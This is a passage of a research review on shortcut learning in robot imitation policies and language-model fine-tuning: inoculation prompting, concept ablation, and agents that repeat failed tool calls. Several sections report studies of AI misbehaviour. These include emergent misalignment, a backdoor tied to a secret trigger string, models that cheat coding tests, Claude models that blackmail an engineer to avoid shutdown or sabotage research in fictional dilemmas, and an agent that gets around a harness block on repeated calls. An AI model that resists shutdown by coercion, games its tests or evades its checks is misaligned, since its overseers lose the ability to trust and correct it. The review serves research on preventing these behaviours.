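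Tong and colleagues caution that too much generated video can harm a policy. They changed the background and lighting in recordings of a two-armed robot folding clothes, mixed these with the originals in different proportions, and scored how stable the policy's predictions were in unfamiliar surroundings. The score was 60 with two generated recordings for every real one, but 37 with three. It recovered to 54 with four, so the drop may partly reflect one bad training run rather than a threshold. On a real robot that picked up a toy, augmentation raised the π0 policy's success rate against new backgrounds from 5% to 85%. The 5% came from training only on real recordings, so the comparison shows that augmentation helps, but not whether choosing the proportion carefully does.

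### Removing the demonstrations that mislead

If the data already include some crossed examples, an engineer can strengthen them by deleting demonstrations that support the shortcut. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate which demonstrations to delete from the policy's own successes and failures. The score of a demonstration ξ is

Ψ(ξ) = E[ (R(τ)/H) Σ Σ ψ((s′, a′), (s, a)) ]

Here τ is a test run of H steps, and R(τ) is 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. The sums run over every step (s′, a′) of the run and every step (s, a) of the demonstration. The influence ψ estimates how much more likely the policy would have been to take action a′ in state s′ if the demonstrated step had slightly more weight in training. It is calculated from the trained network's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining the policy for each demonstration.

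Suppose a policy succeeds in 11 of 25 test runs, and one demonstration has an average influence of 0.1 on the actions in the successful runs and 0.3 on those in the failed runs. The demonstration's score is (11 × 0.1 − 14 × 0.3)/25, or about −0.12, so it does more harm than good and is a candidate for deletion.

Agia and colleagues tested this on a robot that takes a book off a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, which then fell. It succeeded 44% of the time. The method then removed half of the demonstrations, mainly horizontal pulls in front of white, and a policy retrained on the rest succeeded 84% of the time.

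Two other methods did much worse. One searched for states typical of failed runs and singled out the stacked book, which was present whenever the robot failed but did not cause its choice. The other kept the demonstrations with the most consistent movements, which were the horizontal pulls.

The method works only if the shortcut causes failures in some test runs. If the background had always matched the right movement in testing too, the harmful demonstrations would have looked useful. The training data must also contain crossed examples that can be kept when other demonstrations are deleted. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, nobody had filmed the snack bag from the left, so deleting demonstrations could not have taught π0 what to do from that angle.

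### Altering one misleading cue at a time

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes three cues, besides camera angles and backgrounds, that a robot can misuse. Demonstrators reach for the target, so the camera on the robot's wrist usually shows it close up, and a policy may reach for whatever is nearest to that camera. A policy that has only picked up bowls may grasp one when told to push it. Because demonstrators always lift after closing the gripper on an object, a policy may also lift when it has grasped nothing.

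More successful demonstrations would not correct the last error, because they never show what to do after an empty grasp. Liu and colleagues instead make three changes to the data, which they call perturbative training:

- They paste extra objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the gripper, so that the recorded movement is still correct.
- They replace brief instructions with detailed ones in part of the data, such as naming the hand, the object's colour and the place to grip it.
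- They cut up recordings of random movements and failed attempts, and label each piece with what the robot did in it, for example "move the empty gripper left and open it".

They applied these changes to π0.5, a successor to π0, and tested it on 50 new arrangements of objects that it had to put into containers. In separate trials, they measured how often it reached for a distracting object and how often it lifted after grasping nothing.

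| Policy | Success | Reached for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 ordinary demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Added objects in the wrist view | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Detailed instructions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Relabelled pieces | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, no wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |

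Each change mostly affected the error it was meant to fix, which is good evidence that the benefit did not come just from more data or more varied images. Removing the wrist camera stopped most of the reaching for distractors, but the robot then often failed to find the right object. When Liu and colleagues placed the extra objects anywhere in the image, including in the gripper's path, success fell to 40%, probably because the recorded movement would have hit them.

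Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling can't teach a robot to reopen its gripper and try again if no recording shows a robot doing so. Researchers also have to suspect a particular cue before they can design a change that makes it unreliable.

### The same demonstrations, different models

Whether a robot follows the camera angle depends on the model as well as the training data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. When the angles were far apart, π0 followed the camera in 99% of the swapped trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. Replacing SmolVLA's image-and-text model with its predecessor raised the rate to 45%. Another replacement, which scored higher on general image-and-text benchmarks, also took the shortcut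 often, so general ability doesn't protect a policy from it.

SmolVLA, however, succeeded in 10% of the crossed trials, compared with 62% of the trials with familiar pairings. Avoiding the wrong task is easier than doing the right one from an unfamiliar angle. Measurements inside the networks (action margin and attention knockout) suggest that the camera angle affects the planned movement early in every model, and that the models differ in how much the instruction later corrects this.

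Models can also differ in which shortcut they take. *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, a 2026 paper, tested six models in scenes they knew from training but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the location used in the scene's original task every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 trials. π0 went to where the requested object had been in training in 197 of 200 trials. When the experimenters swapped the requested object with another, every model except π0.5 almost always reached for the object's old location and never for the object. These models had learned to connect the object's name with a location, which is why π0 had seemed to follow the instruction in the first test. Even π0.5 first closed its gripper on the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials.

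### Making the image a less convenient guide

Gerigk and colleagues propose a change to training, called task scrubbing, that makes it harder for a policy to recognise the task from the image. They add a small classifier that receives the average of the model's image features and tries to name the task. The total loss is

L = L_action + w L_task

L_action is the usual error in predicting the demonstrator's movements, L_task is the classifier's error, and w is the weight on the second term. The classifier learns to make L_task small. A gradient-reversal layer between the image network and the classifier leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass but flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. If strengthening a feature would help the classifier recognise the task, the reversed gradient pushes the image network to weaken that feature. Wen and colleagues used a similar opponent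 to hide a driver's previous action, but here the opponent is the classifier, which is trained to recover the whole task.

Although the image network was trained to remove information about the task from its features, a new classifier could still identify the task from them after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the method works because these features keep changing during training while the instruction's wording stays the same, which makes the instruction easier to rely on. The table shows their LIBERO results before and after scrubbing.

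| Model | Success, angles swapped | Followed the camera, angles swapped | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with the older image-and-text model | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing failed in one of the three training runs with π0.5. A simpler remedy, penalizing the model's attention to the image, left π0 following the camera in 68% of the crossed trials. Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the left-hand task always came with a purple cup and a blue towel, and the right-hand task with a green cup and no towel. Before scrubbing, SmolVLA with the older image-and-text model followed these cues in every crossed trial.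 Afterwards it never followed them and succeeded every time.

These results depend on a value of w that would be hard to choose in practice. Gerigk and colleagues picked w separately for each model and setting, partly by checking which value gave the best results with swapped pairings. The values for LIBERO ranged from 0.5 to 12. An engineer without crossed trials can't tune w this way, and one who has them could also consider adding crossed demonstrations to the training data. All the experiments also used only two tasks. With hundreds of tasks, the image is often a valid clue to the task, such as when only one scene contains a drawer.

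### Predicting a future without the background

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a label for each task but does need a list of visual changes that shouldn't matter, including camera angle, background, camera type and image noise. The researchers take short clips of robots at work and make altered versions of each. One network learns to give similar codes to all versions of the same clip, so its code should capture what is happening. A second network learns to give similar codes to different clips with the same alteration, so its code should capture how the scene looks. An extra loss term discourages the two codes from overlapping.

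The policy then learns to predict the first code for the next few moments of a demonstration, along with the movements. It also learns to keep the second code out of its summary of the current image. It uses both the prediction and the summary to choose its movements. The two coding networks are needed only during training.

In a LIBERO test with swapped camera angles, ordinary imitation never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73. Predicting the future with a code that still included the look of the scene hardly helped: it also never succeeded, and its score was 0.65. The full method succeeded 58% of the time, with a score of 0.05. On a real robot, it raised success with swapped pairings from 30% to 80%. A version that predicted the code for the present instead of the future did just as well there (83%), so separating the two codes seems to matter more for avoiding the shortcut than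 predicting the future does.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the altered clips alone were enough. A policy that learned from the same clips by ordinary imitation succeeded 38% of the time under changes of camera, lighting, background and noise, compared with 69% for the full method. OpenVLA-OFT, which had no such training, still did better when only the lighting or the background changed, but its success rate fell to 10% when the camera moved.

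The method also helps with some visual changes that aren't on the list. With cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in the foreground, the real robot succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary imitation. But the method targets only the scene's appearance, so a policy may still rely on other cues, such as the arm's starting position or a demonstrator's habits. Kim and colleagues also point out that the same background can be incidental in one task and important in another. A tablecloth doesn't matter for picking up a banana, but a robot that lays the table has to detect whether the cloth is already on it.

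## Language models trained on examples with an unwanted trait

A robot that follows the camera angle makes the right kind of movement in response to the wrong cue. A language model can make that mistake too, but it can also copy an unnecessary part of the demonstration, as children do with a puzzle box. Suppose a company wants its model to answer in capital letters, but all its sample answers are in Spanish as well as in capitals. A model fine-tuned on them will learn both habits, and may answer an English question in Spanish.

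Because fine-tuning on sample answers is behavioural cloning, the loss includes all the text in each answer, even text the company did not want the model to learn from. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect on the model, unlike an example pasted into a prompt.

In the robot experiments, engineers could record crossed demonstrations. The equivalent here would be to rewrite some of the answers in English. In October 2025, two groups proposed an easier remedy, changing the prompts instead of the answers.

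### Asking for the unwanted trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish," before each training example, then drop the instruction after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same method in a separate paper with the same main title.

Tan and colleagues took short maths problems, had a program rewrite the answers in capitalised Spanish, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. They then tested the model on everyday requests from another dataset. When training included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model almost never answered the test requests in Spanish and still often used capitals, though less than without the instruction. When training instead included an instruction to capitalise, the model never used capitals but still answered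 in Spanish.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. In each cell below, the first figure is for the test prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and the second is for the same prompt with "Be concise." added.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 35% / 75% | 4% / 0% |
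| Use capitals | 0% / 0% | 100% / 96% |

The model trained with a neutral instruction scores low in both columns because its answers usually had both traits. No training example contained English text in capitals, so 75% is an impressive result. But with the first test prompt, 61% of the answers from the model trained to "speak Spanish" had both traits or neither, so they fell in neither column.

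The method also works when the traits occur in different examples. After training on an equal mixture of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably replied in French.

### Why asking for a trait can prevent it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. For a choice between languages, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to Spanish. A training step raises the score for Spanish by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose p is 1% without the instruction and 98% with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.02, making it about fifty times smaller. The instruction doesn't mention capitals,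 so the push towards capitals stays the same.

The instruction gives the model another explanation for the Spanish, much as the adult's busy hands explained the head touch according to the rational imitation account.

Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Let T_before and T_after be the level of a trait without the instruction, before and after training. T* is its level in the training answers, and T_prompted is the level that the untrained model shows when it receives the instruction. If training brings the model to T* under the instruction, and a share k of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, then

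T_after − T_before = k (T* − T_prompted)

Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for brevity and the untrained model scores 30. Ordinary training would raise the model's score by 60 points. If an instruction to be brief raises the score to 80, and k is 0.9, inoculated training adds only 9 points. An instruction that raises the score to 100 would leave the model wordier than it was before training, and Wichers and colleagues saw a case of this.

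The formula also predicts when suppressing an unwanted trait will weaken a wanted one. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini learned from answers that were playful and brief. An instruction to be brief removed almost all of the gain in brevity and left most of the playfulness. In another, the answers were empathetic and playful, and the researchers asked for playfulness in order to suppress it. The model then also failed to learn empathy, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic.

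Tan and colleagues tested whether the model's expectations matter, rather than particular words in the instruction. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice." and Spanish when told "You are Bob." Then they trained it on German answers under the instruction "You are Alice." It still spoke Spanish as Bob. A model that had skipped the first stage spoke German even as Bob, because it had not learned to associate Alice with German. The method was less reliable when Alice was associated with capital letters, where "You are Alice." prevented the trait much less than a direct request for capitals did.

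Other results fit the explanation less well. When Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 on programming answers that cheated by returning only the value expected by a test, instructions asking for such answers during training reduced the cheating. None of these instructions had made the model cheat at all before this training. They may have made cheating more likely, but not common enough to appear in the samples. Or the model may have learned during training to associate the instruction with cheating, and so become less likely to cheat without it.

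### Restaurant reviews with a planted correlation

Inoculation can also address a model's reliance on a wrong cue. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review was tagged with the topics it mentioned, such as food or service. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance all had scores of 3 or 4 and the others had scores of 0 to 2. A model could therefore narrow down the score from the tags alone.

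The test was a crossed test, which reversed the correlation so that reviews mentioning ambiance tended to have low scores. A model that relies on mentions of ambiance does badly on it. Wichers and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each of the five scores and averaged the results, so a model couldn't do well by favouring the most common score. They trained at least ten models per condition.

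They tried six inoculating instructions. The best recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. The worst recovered noticeably less, but still did much better than training on unmodified examples and adding a warning in use. Small differences in wording mattered:

- Stating the correlation ("Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews") worked better than telling the model to give such reviews higher scores.
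- Calling ambiance a category worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance".
- Naming the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse than naming ambiance.

An engineer could choose among the instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one makes the original model rely on the tag. In this experiment, that measure had a correlation of 0.90 with success after training. But the correlation includes the irrelevant instructions, so it partly reflects the easy distinction between an instruction that names ambiance and one that names shoe size. The measure may be less useful for choosing between two sensible wordings.

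The method was less reliable in an experiment on flattery. Gemma 2B was trained on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant praised and confirmed it. The risk was that the model would also learn to confirm wrong answers. Telling it during training to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced this, but the instruction worked much less well with "respond" in place of "behave". Asking the model to praise the user during training reduced the praise it later gave, but it still agreed with wrong answers.

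### Insecure code and hidden preferences

In emergent misalignment, a model learns a much broader lesson than its trainers intended. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express hostile views, such as hostility toward humanity, in unrelated conversations, though nothing in the code examples required this.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three kinds of examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. Each kind led the model to give misaligned answers on a test of eight general questions, but adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training nearly eliminated those answers. The models kept the narrow habits they had learned. For example, those trained on insecure code still wrote it, probably because the instruction described malice in general and not the code.

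Tan and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned on such examples treats them as signs of bad intent and changes its overall behavior to match. The instruction supplies the bad intent in advance. Describing a programming assistant as one whose code often contained a subtle error reduced misalignment, but a similar description that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not. Calling the assistant "evil" without also calling it "malicious" worked significantly less well, although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

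A model can acquire a trait that no reader could find in its training examples. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A second copy, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, compared with 10% before training. Earlier work called this effect subliminal learning.

Instructions that mentioned a love of owls prevented the increase, but so did one that said "You hate owls." An instruction about loving birds did not. If the instructions worked because the prompt already explained the trait, asking for the opposite trait should not have worked. Tan and colleagues suspect that the numbers made the word "owl" more prominent in the model without teaching it to like owls, in which case any mention of owls would prevent the increase. They call these results preliminary.

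### Traits that return, and traits that nobody names

Inoculation suppresses a trait in ordinary use but may not remove it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), inoculated versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time when told to be a malicious assistant. Less direct prompts, such as one about risky advice, also brought the behaviour back. Prompts caused more misalignment when their effect on the network's internal state was closer to that of the training instruction (rank correlation 0.89). Text similarity between the prompts and the training instruction was a weaker predictor (0.67).

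Tan and colleagues found that even a harmless-sounding prompt, "You write secure code", caused some misalignment in models trained on insecure code. A company that tests an inoculated model only with its usual prompt could therefore miss this misalignment.

Later experiments have also found large losses of the wanted behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared several methods on three models in a task about sports. The table shows the leakage of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 1, followed by the retention of the wanted one.

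| Training | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 / 89.7% | 0.769 / 94.5% | 0.425 / 49.5% |
| Ordinary inoculation | 0.285 / 19.3% | 0.194 / 14.3% | 0.424 / 25.8% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 / 96.2% | 0.124 / 77.0% | 0.244 / 48.5% |
| Inoculation with a coined word | 0.119 / 98.5% | 0.120 / 89.2% | 0.216 / 48.8% |

Ordinary inoculation greatly reduced leakage in Qwen and Gemma, but both models also lost most of the wanted behaviour. In OLMo, it reduced the wanted behaviour without reducing leakage. The coined word worked well here but failed on a maths task, although the model had learned what the word meant.

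*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) introduces stratified inoculation, which trains on the mixed examples under the inoculating instruction and on a smaller set of clean examples under ordinary prompts. The clean examples serve the same purpose as the crossed demonstrations for the robots, since they show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, but somebody has to find or write them. When examples with the unwanted trait slipped into the clean set, leakage rose at every error rate tested. Mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculating instruction made little difference.

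Some instructions fail to elicit the unwanted trait even before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for bad medical advice or general malice often failed to produce either, possibly because the models refused. The researchers tried ten new wordings and found that asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. As models get better at refusing harmful requests, it may become harder to write an instruction that makes harmful training examples unsurprising.

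The most basic limit is that someone must know which trait to name. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge this, and the owls are an extreme example, because someone reading the numbers would have no reason to mention owls. A partial description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model to become misaligned only when the user's message contained a secret string. An instruction that mentioned malice in response to "an unusual token", without revealing the string, largely prevented this. An instruction that mentioned malice but no such token was much less effective, so the engineer still had to suspect a hidden trigger.

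### Removing a direction inside the network

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025, can deal with a trait that nobody predicted. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers h, and some directions in the space of these numbers correspond roughly to concepts. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for an unwanted concept, the method replaces h during training with

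h′ = h − (h · v) v

This removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), h′ is (3, 0). Later layers then can't use that direction to predict the training answers, so relying on it more wouldn't improve the model's fit to those answers. The engineer stops removing this part once the model is in use. Similarly, an engineer could cover the brake light while a driving policy learns and uncover it once the policy is on the road.

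Researchers can find the directions by first fine-tuning the model in the ordinary way, then looking for the main changes in its activations and reading the texts where those changes are largest. They need to recognise an unwanted concept in those texts, but they don't have to guess it in advance or describe it in a prompt. In tests on emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without harming performance on the training task.

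Concept ablation requires access to the model's internals, whereas inoculation requires only the training text. Ablation also depends on how well the chosen directions isolate the concept. De Haan and colleagues had the same difficulty when their inputs mixed the car's velocity with its previous action. If a direction combines malice with something the task needs, removing it will hurt performance on the task, and if malice also lies along other directions, the model may still learn it.

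### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Both methods specify what the model should not learn. Another approach is to explain what it should learn and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

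The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Another training set had better-reasoned answers to such dilemmas, and a third had conversations in which a user, not the model, faced the dilemma and asked for advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
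|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The answers with better reasoning were written with the help of an extra instruction about ethics, honesty or human oversight, which was removed before training. The assistant refused to misbehave in both the ordinary and the improved examples, but in the ordinary ones it often just carried on with its task, while in the improved ones it explained what was wrong with misbehaving. "Reasoning" here means the explanation given to the user, not any private reasoning beforehand.

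Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Training on the advice examples did improve behaviour in other situations. The resulting model did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's audit, although it was trained on far less text, none of which put the model itself in the dilemma. Narrower training on artificial dilemmas brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than later models.

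The experiments don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting probably improved the explanations, but it may also have improved the advice itself. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, the explanations differed only in the feature they named.

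A closer comparison is *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), in which models were trained on synthetic documents discussing a description of the values they should have, then fine-tuned on identical examples. Models whose documents described different values could learn different values from those examples. The documents settled what the demonstrations had left open, much as a spoken description tells a robot whether the cup or the bowl matters.

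Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on a large collection of documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but that training focused on avoiding harm, so it probably supported the lesson.

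OpenAI got a less encouraging result with different documents and different training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in tests close to the documents' content, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In more realistic conversations and tasks, models scored about the same whether they had been trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. OpenAI calls these results early and does not rule out that other kinds of documents would work better.

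Kutasov and colleagues also used inoculation in reverse, putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved answers. If an instruction that asks for bad behaviour makes bad examples less surprising, it should make good examples more surprising and so strengthen their effect. The instruction did reduce misbehaviour further.

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the company's interpretability team in December, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on advice about dilemmas is therefore better seen as one example of training that generalized than as a general solution.

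Rewards elsewhere in training may also work against explanations. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models try to appear successful mainly because reinforcement learning rewards this on tasks that are hard to check, and that neither character training nor inoculation prompting fixes this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Such tasks reinforce cheating each time it succeeds, so the remedy has to include changing what they reward.

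## Language model agents that repeat the call that just failed

A language model can also pick up an unwanted pattern from its prompt, without any fine-tuning. Suppose an office agent, a small language model that can use tools, tries to look up a colleague with `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the tool is called `find_contact`, so the call returns an error. Most harnesses, the programs that run an agent's calls, add the failed call and the error message to the text the model receives before its next step. This record is meant to correct the model, as saying "Woops!" would, but it is also an example of the wrong call, and small models often write the same call again.

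### How examples in a prompt get copied

A language model predicts each token, a short piece of text, from all the text before it. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, the predictions tend to follow their pattern. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examines what happens when the examples are wrong, using 11 models of up to 20 billion parameters and 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 labelled examples in each prompt. In a simpler task, a prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then ask about beet.

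Consistently false labels in the examples lowered accuracy, usually by more as the number of examples grew. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples suggested, which shows that the models were copying the examples and not just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then looked at what each of the network's layers would have predicted. Examples with true and false labels led to similar accuracy in the early layers, but from a later "critical layer" onward, accuracy fell if the labels were false. GPT-J averaged 37% accuracy with false labels. This rose to 48% when the researchers switched off everything after layer 16. With true labels, switching off those layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

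Much of the copying came from attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information forward from earlier text. Certain heads in the later layers picked out the labels of similar examples and made those labels more likely. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of its total, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with true examples and prompts with false ones by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely helped.

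### Separating the copying from the message

Those prompts did not mark the false examples as false, whereas an error message follows a failed call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether the message outweighs the example. The experiment used a simulated office with twelve tools and tested six models that had been trained to follow instructions. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for instance by dropping an argument or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" instead of "2026-09-19", so every model faced the same mistakes.

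Let C be the text before the attempt and a the failed call. The model's log-probability of writing a, log π(a | C), is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Gumaan calculated it before the attempt, after the call and its error message, and after the same call with a neutral reply that reported neither success nor failure. The differences give two parts:

copying = log π(a | C, a, neutral reply) − log π(a | C)

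meaning = log π(a | C, a, error message) − log π(a | C, a, neutral reply)

The meaning part and the copying part add up to the total change in the log-probability of repeating the call. Useful feedback would make this total negative, which requires a meaning part that is negative and larger in magnitude than the copying part. The results are in nats, and an increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

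| Model | Parameters (billions) | Copying | Meaning | Total | Share of probability on the failed call, before → after | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 23.92 | 14% → 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 18.62 | 12% → 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 13.91 | 1% → 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 21.50 | 1% → 30% | 0% |
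| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 12.41 | 1% → 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 13.91 | 5% → 48% | 27% |

For SmolLM2-135M, having the call in the transcript raised its log-probability by 21.69 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 2.6 billion. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a call is about 20 tokens long and any exact sequence of 20 tokens starts out very unlikely. Tripling the probability of each token would multiply the total by 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. (For Qwen3 and Llama, the two parts don't quite add up to the total, possibly because the averages cover slightly different items.)

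The meaning part is also positive for every model, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because the message names the tool and the argument again. In a second experiment, where the models repaired short Python programs, the error message made a repeat less likely, but only slightly. For SmolLM2-360M, the copying part was 71.02 nats and the meaning part was −0.67 nats.

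Copying also made the correct call more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, because the correct call shares most of its tokens with the failed one. To account for this, the column with two percentages compares four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. In every model, the failed call became more likely relative to the other three. The last column shows how often each model would have written the exact failed call if it always picked the most probable next token. None of the models would have written it before the attempt. Afterwards, the three SmolLM2 models often would have, but Qwen3 and Llama still never would, despite a large shift in probability.

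### Describing the error without quoting the call

Gumaan next changed how the harness recorded the failure. The table shows the effect on the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the standard record and averaged over SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Change to the record | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
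| Error message that quotes the call | +0.71 |
| Same call recorded as failing three times | +4.03 |
| Description of the error in place of the call | −16.37 |
| Only a note that an attempt failed | −18.62 |

The effects of the shorter message, the longer message and the instruction were too small to distinguish from zero. The instruction helped no more than the warning about silly steps helped the children with the puzzle box. Across all six models, replacing the failed call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase in the log-probability of repeating the call. A typical replacement read "attempt 1 failed", followed by the tool's name and "an argument name was not recognised".

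A correction should therefore avoid restating what it rejects. The bare note prevented repeats at least as well as the description, but it gives the model no information to use in writing a better call. A description can also omit details the agent needs. If the agent entered one wrong digit in a long number, it may need to see the number to find the mistake.

### Fewer repeats, but no more tasks solved

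These measurements don't show what happens when an agent makes its own mistakes, so Gumaan had Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each. The model always took the most probable next token. In two conditions, the harness also blocked exact repeats by ruling out the last token of any call that had already failed.

| Record of a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
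|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard, with the instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Standard, with repeats blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description, with repeats blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| None (failed step deleted) | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Describing the error and blocking repeats both reduced looping, but neither helped the agent solve more tasks. In one task, the agent got around the block by adding pieces of the error message to the same wrong call. Many of its failures were unrelated to repetition, since 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call. The instruction raised the success rate, but Gumaan could not identify why. Its effect on repetition is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 44 points fewer repeats to 12 points more.

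Deleting the failed step led to by far the most repetition. It restores the text that led to the mistake, and a model that always takes the most probable token will then make the same mistake again. Yet according to Gumaan, *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends clearing the context. In Yang's model, errors compound over a series of calls, as in the hundred-step robot task, and each call is more likely to fail while an earlier failed attempt remains in the context. Yang fitted the model to data from a programming benchmark and estimated that the error rate is about seven times higher after a failure. For a task of ten calls with a 2% error rate each, that increase would cut the chance of success from 82% to about 22%.

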